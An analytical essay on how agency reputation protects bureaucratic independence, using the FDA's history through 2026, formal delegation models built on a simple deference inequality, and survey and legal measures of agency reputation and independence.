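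In July 1962 Morton Mintz of the Washington Post published an article about Frances Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug, thalidomide, off the market. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to Mintz, and the FDA had confirmed the details. Carpenter describes it as "a carefully timed leak" to help Kefauver's drug bill. President John F. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and in October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which let the FDA judge whether drugs work and regulate research on patients.

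Kelsey had refused the drug, so the leak does not make the FDA's reputation false, but it does show that politicians sometimes build up an agency's reputation for their own purposes. Kefauver wanted the bill and Kennedy honored Kelsey in public, so neither was deferring to the FDA against his own wishes. The members of Congress who had let the bill stall are more likely to have deferred in that way, but, as with Wiley's law, some of them may instead have changed their minds.

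The following two decades provide better evidence. FDA officials used the amendments to remove ineffective drugs already on sale, and the courts repeatedly sided with them. Drug companies complained of delay, and conservative economists opposed the amendments, but they were divided and achieved little. Carpenter uses this record to reject the idea that industry had captured the FDA. Drug companies and the American Medical Association, which had supported Wiley in 1906, strongly opposed many of the powers the agency later gained.

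### How the reputation weakened

Early critics of the FDA's slowness pointed to the "drug lag", the delay between a drug's arrival in Europe and its approval in the United States. When AIDS and cancer patients complained about delays in the 1980s, they could point to people who were dying while they waited. Carpenter finds that these attacks on the agency's moral reputation changed its behavior far more than the drug lag argument had. The FDA let patients who had no alternative take experimental drugs. It also began to approve some drugs after fewer trials, or on early signs of benefit instead of evidence that patients lived longer.

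Many historians say that activists forced these reforms on the FDA, whereas Carpenter sees them as a skillful response that preserved the agency's power. It is hard to tell which account is right, because the FDA would have made much the same reforms whether it was giving in or adapting.

In 1992 the FDA, short of money and under pressure to work faster, began charging companies a fee for each new drug application. The former FDA employee writing in Asterisk credits the fees with much of the agency's later improvement, including a staff that more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. But the fees also made people suspect that the agency was working for the industry. In 2010 Carpenter favored keeping the money, calling it a tax, and cutting its link to the agency's performance.

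In 2004 the FDA failed to act quickly on growing evidence that Vioxx, a best-selling painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who said the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. Two polls six years apart can't show how much of this fall Vioxx caused. Carpenter also blames officials whom President George W. Bush appointed to carry out an antiregulatory agenda, and says many talented people left the agency during those years.

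The FDA gained legal powers in the same decade that its public approval fell. Miller points out in Issues in Science and Technology that new laws let the agency dictate the wording of drug labels, require trials after approval and restrict the sale of risky drugs. Carpenter wrote that the agency's reputation and power had both declined. Miller agrees about the reputation but thinks the power had grown. Growing power alongside a declining reputation fits poorly with a theory in which power rests on reputation, though a safety scandal may well persuade legislators that a regulator needs more authority even as it lowers the public's opinion of that regulator.

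The COVID-19 pandemic further weakened the link between reputation and performance. The FDA made early mistakes with tests, but it quickly told vaccine makers what evidence it would need, and its reviewers worked around the clock to authorize effective vaccines in record time. The Asterisk essay describes this as a triumph followed by one of the sharpest falls in reputation in the agency's history, as opinion on the vaccines split along party lines. Unlike the well-publicized good work in Carpenter's cases from the early 1900s, the vaccines did not win the agency supporters in both parties.

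Even long before 2025, the FDA's reputation did not always protect its decisions on particular products from interference by political appointees. Miller gives examples from administrations of both parties. Under Bush, Commissioner Lester Crawford overruled a decision to allow sales of the Plan B contraceptive without a prescription. Under an earlier commissioner, David Kessler, the agency approved a female condom of doubtful quality after the health secretary said that delay was unacceptable.

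### The charge of excessive caution

Miller's main objection is that the pursuit of reputation makes an agency too cautious. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a useful one from patients. The victims of a harmful drug are visible, and the official responsible may face hearings, headlines and the end of a career, whereas hardly anyone notices when a useful drug arrives late. Officials who want to protect the agency's reputation, or their own, will therefore tend to delay or refuse approval whenever they are unsure. As evidence, Miller cites the growing number of trials and patients behind each application and the sharply rising cost of bringing a drug to market.

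Carpenter replies that the FDA has been flexible about many drugs, including those for HIV and cancer, which can't be explained simply by saying that regulators are overcautious. He also told Pharmaceutical Executive that people exaggerate the conflict between safety and access. In his view, strict testing gives doctors and patients confidence in the drugs they use, and the market benefits from that trust.

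The former FDA employee writing in Asterisk concedes more to the critics, agreeing with some qualification that FDA reviews have delayed treatments and made drugs too expensive to develop. But the former employee also writes that the drug lag has disappeared and that in recent years the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. The FDA may even approve some drugs too quickly. A paper that Carpenter led linked its rush to approve drugs on time with more safety problems after they went on sale, although agency staff disputed the paper.

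Miller's argument probably holds best for diseases with few or unorganized patients. Once patients organize, the victims of delay become visible too, and concern for reputation pushes officials to move faster, as it did with AIDS. In both cases officials respond to the mistakes that people notice, so an agency whose independence rests on reputation can err in predictable ways even when no politician interferes.

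Carpenter's theory requires that the FDA's skill was unique, and Miller also gives a reason to doubt this. From 1992 to 1994 the agency had the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit technical consultancy, review five supplements to drug applications. Mitre's recommendations matched the FDA's on all five, and its reviews took two to four months and cost between $20,000 and $70,000. Five supplements are a very small sample, and a supplement is usually easier to judge than a new drug. But if contractors can do much of the work, the part politicians can't easily replace may be the trust that companies, doctors and foreign regulators place in an FDA approval.

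### Staff losses and overruled reviewers

Historians do not yet have the letters and memoranda from 2025 and 2026, and much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials. The dates given below are therefore more certain than the motives.

The Senate confirmed Makary, a surgeon and critic of the government's COVID-19 policies, on March 25, 2025. About a week later, the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, carried out mass firings that left hundreds of FDA positions vacant, according to the NPR report *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (Michigan Public, 2026). Asterisk reports that the agency lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to staff cuts.

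The FDA's losses were heaviest among its senior career officials. Virtually all of them left during the first year of Trump's second term, some under pressure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs* (2026). The drug center, the agency's largest division, had six directors in one year. One of them, the cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, clashed with Makary over drug reviews and announced his retirement after three weeks in the job.

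Vinay Prasad, whom Makary chose to run the center for vaccines and biotechnology, repeatedly overruled its vaccine staff to restrict who could get new COVID-19 shots. In an internal memo in November 2025, he claimed, without publishing evidence, that the FDA had linked COVID-19 vaccines to the deaths of ten children, and used the claim to justify a planned overhaul of vaccine approval. A dozen former commissioners publicly condemned the plan. By May 2026, the agency had released neither the plan nor its analysis of the deaths.

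In February 2026 the FDA refused to consider Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. Moderna said it would formally challenge the decision and asked the White House to step in, and within days the agency agreed to consider the application. More than half a dozen other companies complained that the FDA had rejected their drugs or asked for more studies after its staff had given them the go-ahead. Prasad oversaw most of these drugs. Specialty drugmakers and groups for patients with rare diseases campaigned against him, and he left in April, the second time in less than a year that such opposition had forced him out.

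### Ten days in May 2026

Federal law requires companies to get the FDA's permission to sell e-cigarettes. The agency had permitted only tobacco and menthol flavors because officials feared that fruit flavors would attract children. Manufacturers sued, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FDA's right to refuse fruit-flavored products (Fortune, 2026).

On May 2, 2026, Trump had lunch at his Florida golf club with tobacco executives and lobbyists who complained about the FDA. According to a New York Times investigation, republished in the Miami Herald as *With a friend in Trump, the tobacco industry secures a lucrative win* (2026), Trump then telephoned Makary, who did not answer, and complained to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and Makary's superior. Makary kept arguing against flavored vapes over the next week, while Kennedy and others stopped supporting him.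 Staff at Kennedy's department began drafting a new policy.

Around May 5 the FDA authorized its first fruit-flavored vapes. On May 8 it bypassed its normal rulemaking process and issued guidance that could let large tobacco companies sell flavored products too. Makary resigned on May 12 and told associates that he could not in good conscience lead an agency with such a policy.

Reporters gave several reasons for Makary's departure. A health official told NPR that vapes were the deciding issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted an administration official as saying that Kennedy had decided to remove Makary and the White House had then agreed. Makary had also angered anti-abortion groups, which accused him of delaying a review of the abortion pill mifepristone. These accounts are compatible, since a commissioner with so many opponents would have had little support left when the president turned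 against him.

Tobacco companies had donated millions of dollars to Trump's political groups, but the New York Times found no definitive evidence that donations or lobbying produced the guidance. A White House spokesman said that Trump wanted to help smokers quit and that science alone guided the administration's health policy. Public health experts consider vapes less harmful than cigarettes. *Marty Makary's Irrational Resistance to Flavored Nicotine Vapes Drove His FDA Resignation* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that it was Makary who let emotion override the science. The president may therefore have been correcting the excessive caution that Miller describes, but he still imposed his view on an agency that had a different one.

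In November, a week after Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Makary publicly accused the White House of corruption. He told Politico that White House and health department aides had pressed him to approve more vapes and cater to lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). Calley Means, a former adviser to Kennedy, had made similar charges two days earlier, as reported in CBS News' *Former RFK Jr. adviser accuses Susie Wiles, other Trump officials of corruption* (2026). The White House disputed Means's claims and did not immediately respond to Makary's. Makary has an obvious interest in this account, but it matches what officials told reporters in May.

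### The Overton nomination

On August 19, 2026, Trump chose Heidi Overton, a physician and White House policy aide, to succeed Makary. She needed the approval of a Senate committee with twelve Republicans and eleven Democrats, so one Republican could block her by joining a united Democratic opposition. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, called her part in the administration's efforts to change childhood vaccine recommendations "almost disqualifying" (Lindsey, 2026, *White House drops Heidi Overton's FDA nomination*). Her views on abortion drugs and flavored vapes also cost her support (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

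The White House withdrew the nomination on November 17, the day before the committee was due to vote. Cassidy said he was surprised and had been having productive conversations about the nomination, so her defeat was perhaps less certain than the White House believed.

On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner, one of his advisers, acting commissioner of the FDA, a role she had held before. Her predecessor, Kyle Diamantas, had resigned effective December 4, according to Beach (2026) in *Kennedy appoints Sara Brenner to temporarily lead FDA*. Gardner (2026) noted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term.

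### Whether Carpenter's theory survives

The FDA's reputation did not protect its vape policy. The agency had an established scientific review, a unanimous Supreme Court ruling and a commissioner willing to argue with the president, yet the policy changed in less than a week. This is consistent with Carpenter's theory, in which a good reputation stops leaders only when overruling the agency would hurt them. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump had asked his advisers how his base felt about vapes before he rebuked Makary for moving slowly. Carpenter describes leaders making this kind of calculation, and in this case it went against the agency.

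Another explanation is that the FDA had lost its reputation before Trump's appointees arrived. A New York Times article discussed in the Asterisk essay attributes the loss to the agency's own missteps over many years, while the essay attributes it to a general collapse of trust in institutions. Neither explains the timing very well, because public approval had already fallen to 36 percent by 2006, and nothing on the scale of 2025 followed for almost two decades.

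The party split over COVID-19 vaccines fits the timing better. Wiley and Pinchot had allies in both parties, but after the pandemic a Republican administration could overrule the FDA's vaccine staff and expect many of its voters to approve. If this is right, an agency's average rating matters less than whether the leader's own supporters trust it. One agency's history isn't enough to show this, particularly as the administration also cut staff at many agencies that had nothing to do with vaccines.

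Outside groups still limited what the administration could do, but unevenly. Moderna got its application accepted by appealing to the White House against the FDA's own leaders, so a company restrained the president's appointees with the president's help. The drugmakers and patient groups that drove out Prasad did broadly the same. The former commissioners' protest may have stopped the vaccine overhaul, although nobody has shown that it did. Tobacco companies and anti-abortion groups, which are also audiences of the agency, worked against Makary. Carpenter's theory allows for this, since he expects audiences to want different things, but it means that an agency's audiences will not always defend its judgment.

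Overton's nomination is the clearest case of a limit on the White House. Republican senators withheld their support from a president of their own party, partly over vaccines. Reputation gave some senators a reason to object, and their objection mattered because the law requires the Senate's consent for a permanent commissioner. That requirement does not cover acting commissioners, however, and two weeks later Kennedy put his own adviser in charge.

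No outside group managed to protect the career staff. A company or patient group notices when the FDA rejects a particular drug, and it knows whom to blame. The departure of several hundred reviewers harms everyone a little, and much of the harm comes later, so nobody has the same reason to fight it. This may be the most serious gap in the protection Carpenter describes, because the staff's work earned the FDA its reputation. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs on November 12, 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Nathan Downing, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, told Bilodeau that the new Congress was unlikely to end the shortage quickly.

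## Formal models of when a leader defers to an expert agency

Historical cases show leaders deferring to some agencies and overruling others, but they don't show how much disagreement a leader will tolerate. Formal models of delegation address this by comparing what a leader loses by accepting the agency's preferred outcome with what the leader loses by deciding without the agency's knowledge. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) treats this as the trade-off a legislature faces when deciding whether to set policy itself or leave it to an expert body.

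### The deference inequality

A simple version of these models uses only three numbers. Consider a fisheries bureau that limits how much boats may catch. The fish stock is measured from the level the leader wants, so the leader's target is 0. The bureau's target is b, which is somewhat higher. The actual stock depends on the policy plus a shock, which is how well the fish happened to breed that year. Only the bureau observes the shock before choosing the policy. The shock averages zero, and its variance (the average of its square) is V. The leader's loss is the square of the distance between the actual stock and 0, so large misses hurt far more than small ones.

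If the leader acts alone, the best available policy is 0. The shock then passes straight through to the fish stock, and the leader loses V on average. If the leader defers, the bureau cancels out the shock and brings the stock to exactly b, so the leader loses b² every time. Overruling the bureau may also carry a political cost, C, if its allies can make trouble. The leader therefore defers when

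b² ≤ V + C

Suppose that V is 1 and the bureau has no allies, so C is 0. A bureau with b = 0.8 causes the leader a loss of 0.64, which is less than V, so the leader defers to it. A bureau with b = 1.2 causes a loss of 1.44, and the leader overrules it. The leader would defer to this second bureau only if it had enough allies to raise C to at least 0.44.

The published models are richer than the one here. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) uses the same kind of policy and shock but measures the leader's loss as distance rather than squared distance, which changes the calculations more than the reasoning. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a leader who lets an agent take its ideal action loses the square of their disagreement, as here, but the disagreement can vary with circumstances. For example, a fisheries bureau might agree with the leader in good years but disagree when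 stocks are low.

V and C roughly correspond to Carpenter's two conditions for deference. V is the benefit a leader gives up by ignoring the agency's abilities, and C is the damage the agency's coalition can do. Bertelli and Busuioc note that the first condition fits the formal literature on expertise, while the second is specific to research on reputation. V differs from Carpenter's first condition, which concerns benefits that the public recognizes, because the leader in the model cares about the outcome even if no voter notices it.

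The two conditions also produce different kinds of deference. A leader would leave the bureau with b = 0.8 alone even if no coalition supported it, so this deference is hard to distinguish from willingly granted discretion. A leader who faces b = 1.2 and C = 0.5 would take the decision back if the coalition didn't exist. This second case is the clearest form of autonomy, and Pinchot's fees are probably an example of it.

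### What happens when expertise or allies are lost

The model so far assumes that the bureau observes the whole shock. If it loses staff and can no longer predict part of the shock, with variance R, the leader's expected loss from deferring becomes b² + R. For the bureau with b = 0.8, an R of 0.5 raises that loss from 0.64 to 1.14, and a leader who used to defer now overrules it. An agency's protection thus depends on how much more it knows than the leader does. Better advice from another source, including an AI system, would also narrow that gap, by increasing what the leader knows.

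Losing allies matters to fewer agencies. It exposes those that disagree most with the leader, but it makes no difference to a fully expert agency whose b² is below V, because the leader was deferring to that agency for its knowledge. An election can expose an agency just as suddenly, since a new leader with different aims may raise b from 0.8 to 1.2 without any change at the agency.

C is a sum over an agency's audiences, and a leader may fear only some of them. When Trump asked his advisers how his base felt about vapes, he was estimating the part of C that mattered to him.

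### Why the leader can't simply take the knowledge

In the simple model, the leader can work out the shock from the bureau's choice. If the leader knows that the bureau wants an outcome of 0.8 and sees it choose a policy of 0.5, the shock must have been 0.3. The leader can then change the policy to −0.3 and get an outcome of 0, so the leader should let the bureau choose a policy and then overrule it every time. A bureau that expects this will disguise what it knows, and both sides end up worse informed.

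*A Theory of Policy Expertise* (Callander 2008) traces the loophole to earlier models' treatment of expertise as a single piece of information, which lets one recommendation turn a layperson into an expert. In Callander's model, a recommendation reveals only part of what the expert knows, so a leader who departs from it is partly guessing. For instance, a commissioner who learns that reviewers would approve a drug at one dose can't deduce what a different dose would do. *Communication in a Complicated World* (Callander and Lambert 2016) presents a model in which the expert's advantage is even greater.

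Callander's theory predicts that leaders can delegate an issue only if it is complex enough. If the theory is right, expertise gives an agency little protection on questions that become easy once someone has answered them.

A leader may also promise to let an agency's decisions stand and then reverse the first unwelcome one. *Delegation without Commitment* (Baker and Kornhauser 2017) models a leader who must resolve a series of claims, knows less about them than the agent does, and cannot make a binding promise to defer. It finds that deferring is still in the leader's interest in a broad set of cases. Deference can therefore last without legal protection, as it did for Pinchot's bureau, but only while it serves the leader's interest. Economists justify independent central banks with a different model, in which leaders need legal commitments because they are tempted to let inflation rise.

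### Why officials become experts

The inequality takes the agency's knowledge as given, whereas Gailmard and Patty ask why an official would acquire it. Mastering an agency's procedures, records and subject takes years, and much of that knowledge is worth little to another employer. An official who acquires it may then lose the job, or see the knowledge used for policies they dislike.

Their model has two periods. The legislature decides how far an official may move policy in either direction, and the official decides whether to make the effort to learn about the shock. Gailmard and Patty call officials who care about policy "zealots" and those who care only about pay "slackers." Private employers pay more than the government in the second period, so slackers leave, and because they plan to leave, they don't learn about the shock. A zealot stays if influence over policy is worth more than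 the lost pay, so the legislature can use discretion instead of higher pay to keep zealots, but not slackers.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature gives uninformed officials no discretion, because they would know no more than it does and would only pull policy toward their own views. Officials without discretion gain nothing from being informed. Two outcomes are possible. In a "regime of clerkship", named after Carpenter's phrase, nobody learns, everyone eventually leaves, and officials carry out simple instructions. In "politicized competence", zealots learn, stay and get some control over policy.

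The legislature would most like a civil service of neutral experts, but this is not a possible outcome because people without policy views have no reason to become experts. The legislature therefore has to accept some disagreement to get any expertise. The problem would disappear if officials wanted exactly what the legislature wanted, but Gailmard and Patty regard such agreement as exceptional.

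Job security matters because, in the model, learning pays off over a career but not over a single period. The safer the job, the more effort an official is willing to put into learning. If officials expect to lose their jobs quickly, nobody learns. Learning also stops if government pay is too low, if the skill is too hard to acquire, or if officials and the legislature disagree so much that the legislature would never give them any discretion. The same happens if nearly every possible recruit is a zealot, because each can leave and trust a successor to learn instead. Officials also have no reason to learn if outcomes are easy to predict.

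The agency's advantage in knowledge in the deference inequality is therefore partly the result of past leaders' restraint. A leader who routinely overrules officials avoids the loss of b² immediately, but the damage to expertise comes later, as experienced people leave and their replacements see no point in learning as much. A leader who expects to be gone by then has little reason to care about that damage. Gailmard and Patty claim only that secure tenure encourages expertise, not that legislators created tenure for that purpose.

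Politicians cannot sign a contract promising not to meddle, and officials cannot sign one promising good performance. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that well-designed wages and promotion standards can partly make up for this and persuade committed officials to invest in expertise and stay. The right design depends on whether private employers value their expertise. A drug reviewer whom pharmaceutical companies would like to hire presumably needs different terms from an expert in land records.

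Disagreement may even be useful to the leader. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), an agent whose views differ somewhat from the leader's investigates more thoroughly than one who agrees, and the leader benefits without paying for the extra work. The leader does best with an expert who partly shares the leader's leanings but is less certain. This holds whether the expert decides or only advises. A leader who fills an agency with like-minded people may therefore face less resistance but also get less information.

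### Agencies that shape the leader's options

An agency can also influence policy through its capacity to carry it out. *Organizational Capacity* (Ting 2011) models capacity as an investment that makes a policy work better once it is chosen. Training inspectors or building a laboratory would be examples. The agency is better placed than the legislature to make these investments, and by choosing among them it can limit what the legislature can sensibly do.

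How disagreement with the legislature affects an agency's investment in skills depends on whether the agency can tie that investment to one particular policy. If it cannot, its skills would serve the legislature's plan as well as its own, so it invests less as the disagreement grows, and the legislature may hand over authority to encourage investment. If the agency can target its investment and is professional enough, it invests more as the disagreement grows. The legislature then keeps the formal decision, but must choose between its own policy carried out badly and a policy nearer the agency's wishes carried out well.

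Suppose the leader would suffer a loss of 1.5 if the agency carried out the leader's plan poorly. An agency that wants a policy of 1.2 can get its way even with no allies and no secret knowledge, because accepting that policy gives the leader a smaller loss of 1.44, the square of 1.2. The small experiments in Carpenter's history look like investments in this kind of advantage. By the time Congress voted on rural mail, the Post Office had carriers, routes and revenue figures for that program but not for any rival plan.

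Bertelli and Busuioc describe strategic capacity-building, in which an agency may acquire expertise because expertise makes delegation worthwhile to a politician who would otherwise disagree with the agency too much to delegate. They argue that officials may then add to, drop or replace priorities that a party set out before an election, and that the officials' advantage can grow as the relationship continues.

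### The accountability objection

Bertelli and Busuioc's wider objection is that voters cannot control an agency that politicians cannot control, because people influence policy by electing politicians. If the leader wants what voters want, and an expert agency with b = 1.2 has enough allies to protect it, voters lose 1.44 instead of the 1 they would lose if the leader took over.

Legislators normally control an agency by setting limits in advance, through procedures and instructions in the law, and by checking on it afterwards, through hearings and sanctions. A good reputation weakens the limits because it lets the agency build a new coalition after the law has passed and use it to move politicians away from what the original majority agreed. It also weakens the later checks, because legislators tend to investigate when constituents complain, and a popular agency attracts few complaints.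 A legislator who acts against it anyway gains little and may lose votes.

Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA, which Bertelli and Busuioc cite, gives some support to this. The agency's public advisory committees review the riskiest drugs, which more often turn out to have safety problems. Yet the FDA was less likely to face a hostile hearing in Congress when it had consulted a committee in public. Bertelli and Busuioc take this to mean that public consultation shields the agency from scrutiny. It might also mean that legislators thought the agency had taken reasonable care with a difficult drug, in which case fewer hearings would be little cause for concern.

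Their point about undeserved reputations is harder to answer. In the deference inequality, C depends on audiences' beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose a bureau with b = 0.8 can no longer predict most of the shock, so that R is 0.8. Deferring to it gives the leader a loss of 1.44, the same as deferring to a fully expert bureau with b = 1.2, and a C of 0.44 protects both bureaus. The failing bureau's allies may not know it is failing. In an experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Sharon Gilad, which Bertelli and Busuioc also cite, familiar symbols improved people's attitudes to public bodies and could offset experience of poor service.

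A broad coalition does not solve this problem, because even diverse groups can all differ from the general public. Bertelli and Busuioc think reputation helps democracy only when an agency's audiences represent voters better than politicians do.

Politicians may also appear to defer to an agency because doing so shields them from blame. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model a politician who can set policy or leave it to an expert official, and identify conditions under which delegation provides plausible deniability. According to Bertelli and Busuioc's summary, this requires that politicians know more than voters about what the agency will do, that the agency's expertise could help voters, and that politicians care about policy as well as re-election. Voters then can't tell a helpful delegation from a harmful one. In such a case the agency is giving the leader cover, and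 it would lose its apparent independence if the two seriously disagreed.

### The reply to the objection

Defenders of autonomy can question whether tighter political control would serve voters better. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe situations in which accountability makes an official less likely to act in the public's interest. Voters who are rational but poorly informed sometimes reward a bad action and punish a good one, which gives an official who depends on their approval a reason to choose the bad one. A president can face the same incentive, and might overrule an agency that is correct but unpopular.

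The objection also assumes that the leader wants roughly what voters want. Suppose instead that an adviser has moved the leader's aim to −0.5, while voters still want 0 and the bureau wants 0.8. The distance between leader and bureau is now 1.3, and its square is 1.69. The bureau's expertise, worth 1, is no longer enough to protect it, so C must be at least 0.69. If the leader does take over, voters lose 1.25 on average, 0.25 from the leader's changed aim and 1 from the shock. Under the bureau they would have lost 0.64. Protecting the bureau therefore helps voters in this case, although it hurts them when the leader shares their aim.

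Bertelli and Busuioc accept that autonomy based on reputation has improved policy in documented cases and that a patronage system with strong political control does not improve administration. They make the fairly modest request that scholars count the harm to democracy as well as the benefits.

Another reply is that agencies keep their independence only while they perform well. This reply works better where failures are frequent and visible, because reputation is then generally a reasonable guide to ability. When letters stop coming, for example, people notice within days. Reputation is a poor guide where failures are rare and catastrophic, as in bank supervision. Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority after a financial crisis exposed its misjudgment of the banks, but supervisors may go many years without such a crisis.

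### What the models leave out

The leader in these models cares about getting the right outcome, but real leaders may care about other things. Dessein and Holden (2021) review experiments in which many people gave up expected earnings to keep control of a decision. If keeping power is worth 0.4 to a leader, the loss from deferring to the bureau with b = 0.8 rises to 1.04, and expertise alone is no longer enough to keep that bureau independent. A leader may also want credit for announcing a policy and not care about its results, in which case the agency's ability to predict them is worth nothing to the leader.

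C can even be negative. Bertelli and Busuioc observe that populist leaders win credit with their supporters for defying established authority. If attacking the bureau gains a leader 0.4, V + C falls to 0.6, just below the 0.64 that the leader loses by deferring to it. The bureau's reputation among experts then hurts it, because the leader's supporters distrust those experts.

Leaders can also misjudge how much they know. They decide whether to defer using their own estimate of V, which may be far too low. Bad advice can be worse than none. If an adviser invents a shock of size 1 and the leader adjusts policy to cancel it, the average loss rises from 1 to 2, because the real shock remains and the leader has added an error to it. The leader would still expect a good result, so their own calculation would not favor going back to the agency.

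The most serious omission is dismissal, since the leader in the simple model can overrule the experts but not replace them. Gailmard and Patty include insecure jobs, but only as a fixed probability of leaving, whereas a real leader can choose whom to remove and when. If the earlier bureau with b = 1.2 has a C of 0.6, the leader loses 1.6 by overruling it and 1.44 by deferring, and so prefers to defer. But the leader could also replace its staff with loyal people who know nothing about fish. Policy would then be as inaccurate as if the leader acted alone, a loss of 1, and any political trouble from the dismissals would add to that loss. If the trouble adds less than 0.44, the leader does better by replacing the staff.

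At the FDA, outside groups fought much harder over particular drugs than over the departure of reviewers. If this is typical, coalitions make it hard for leaders to overrule an agency but leave it fairly easy to remove its staff. Legal limits on dismissal would then protect agencies in a way that reputation does not, provided that courts enforce them before the staff have gone.

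## Surveys and personnel records on reputation, independence and skill

Researchers have rough measures of disagreement, expertise and political cost, the three parts of the deference inequality. They ask officials about agencies' political leanings and skill, ask citizens for their opinions of agencies, and count the protections written into statutes. However, few of these measures record what a leader did.

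### What citizens think of agencies

In the conference paper *Measuring Bureaucratic Reputation* (2017), Lee and Van Ryzin wrote thirty questionnaire statements about Carpenter's four sides of a reputation and about people's feelings toward an agency. Twenty academic experts helped revise them. The published version, *Measuring bureaucratic reputation* (2019), tested a scale on more than 300 American citizens. The scale still covers all four sides but combines them into a single score.

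People closer to an agency seem to judge it in more detail. *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies* (Overman, Busuioc and Wood, 2020) surveyed 2,100 stakeholders of the European Chemicals Agency and measured each aspect of the agency's reputation separately. A chemicals company has reason to distinguish the agency's technical skill from its fairness, while a citizen who has never dealt with the agency probably has only a general impression.

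The citizen scale also works outside the United States. *The bureaucratic reputation scale* (Andreeva and Willems, 2025) used it to ask people in New Zealand, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands about their national banks. Respondents interpreted the questions in the same way, so researchers can compare scores directly across the four countries.

In *Bureaucratic reputation in the eyes of citizens*, Lee and Van Ryzin analyzed a 2013 Pew survey in which 1,500 people rated twelve American agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NASA had better reputations than the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Education. Ratings also varied with people's political ideology and general trust in government.

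The link with ideology matters because agencies with the same average approval can have very different supporters. Suppose two agencies each have 60 percent approval in a country divided equally between Party A and Party B. The first has the approval of 60 percent of each party, and the second has the approval of 90 percent of Party A and 30 percent of Party B. A president from Party B would risk offending twice as many of his own voters by overruling the first agency as by overruling the second.

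Support from only one party is therefore not the diverse support that Carpenter describes, even if it includes doctors, scientists and trade unions. Such support can still help an agency while that party controls the legislature, but the protection may end at the next election. The CDC's high rating in 2013 predates the party split over COVID-19 vaccines, so it is a poor guide to the agency's position today.

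### Criticism in the press

Newspapers provide a record of an agency's reputation over time. In *How does organizational task matter for the reputation of public agencies?*, Verhoest, Boon and colleagues (2021) studied 20 agencies in Denmark and 20 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, from 2006 to 2015. For almost all of them, they read every article that mentioned the agency in one leading newspaper per country, and recorded a "reputational threat" whenever an article contained an explicit negative opinion of the agency.

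Of 13,291 articles, 1,217 (about 9 percent) contained a threat. The share ranged from zero for some agencies to more than a third for the most criticized. Agencies that only regulate drew a larger share of critical coverage than agencies that only deliver services, and the criticism covered their expertise, morals and procedures as well as their results. This evidence favored the researchers' hypothesis that regulators might attract more criticism because they force people to do things, over the competing hypothesis that service agencies might attract more because people can easily see their failures.

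Agencies that members of parliament asked about more often also received more criticism in the press, and either could have caused the other. The study is also limited as a measure of reputation. Both newspapers lean center-right, so they may be harder on regulators than other papers. More importantly, the study counts criticism, which may not affect how free an agency is to act.

### Legal protection and perceived influence

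Political scientists long sorted American agencies into two groups, independent commissions and everything else. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) replaced this division with two scores for each of 321 agencies and bureaus, estimated by a statistical model from 50 legal features. The first score measures limits on choosing and removing an agency's leaders, such as fixed terms, for-cause protection and required qualifications. The second measures limits on political review of the agency's decisions, such as having its own funding, using its own lawyers in court, or being exempt from review by the White House budget office. The average on each scale is about 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

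| Agency | Limits on choosing leaders | Limits on reviewing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.05 | 3.42 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |
| NASA | 1.82 | −0.12 |
| Office of National Drug Control Policy | 0.28 | −0.73 |

The Federal Aviation Administration and NASA show why one score would not be enough to measure independence. The head of the aviation agency has a five-year term but no for-cause protection, while many of the agency's decisions get no outside review. NASA's statute restricts who can hold certain senior posts, but the White House reviews its budget and the defense secretary can review its actions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve, had the highest score for limits on review, at 4.03.

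The scores are an imperfect measure of independence because they are based on which features occur together, and some of those features do not make an agency more independent of anyone. For example, agencies with inspectors general, who report to Congress, score higher on the second scale. Selin suggests that Congress adds such checks to agencies that are otherwise hard to control.

Selin then compared the index with a survey from 2007 and 2008, in which senior federal officials rated the White House's influence over their agency's policy from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Across 86 agencies, officials at those with more protection from review reported less influence. The predicted rating was about 3.7 for an agency designed like the drug policy office and about 2.5 for one designed like the Federal Reserve. Limits on choosing leaders made no clear difference. But agencies with one kind of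 protection often have the other, so 86 may be too few to separate the two effects reliably.

Officials may report little White House influence because the president has already put like-minded people in charge and has little need to intervene. Two later surveys, conducted in 2014 under President Barack Obama and in 2020 under Trump, support this explanation. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, analyzed answers from 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. On the same scale, officials in ordinary executive agencies rated White House influence at 2.93 in 2014 and 3.05 in 2020, while officials in independent agencies rated it at 1.82 and 2.19. But officials in independent agencies rated the influence of their own political appointees at about 3.1 in both years, roughly the same as in executive agencies, and the rating was about 3.4 in the best-known commissions.

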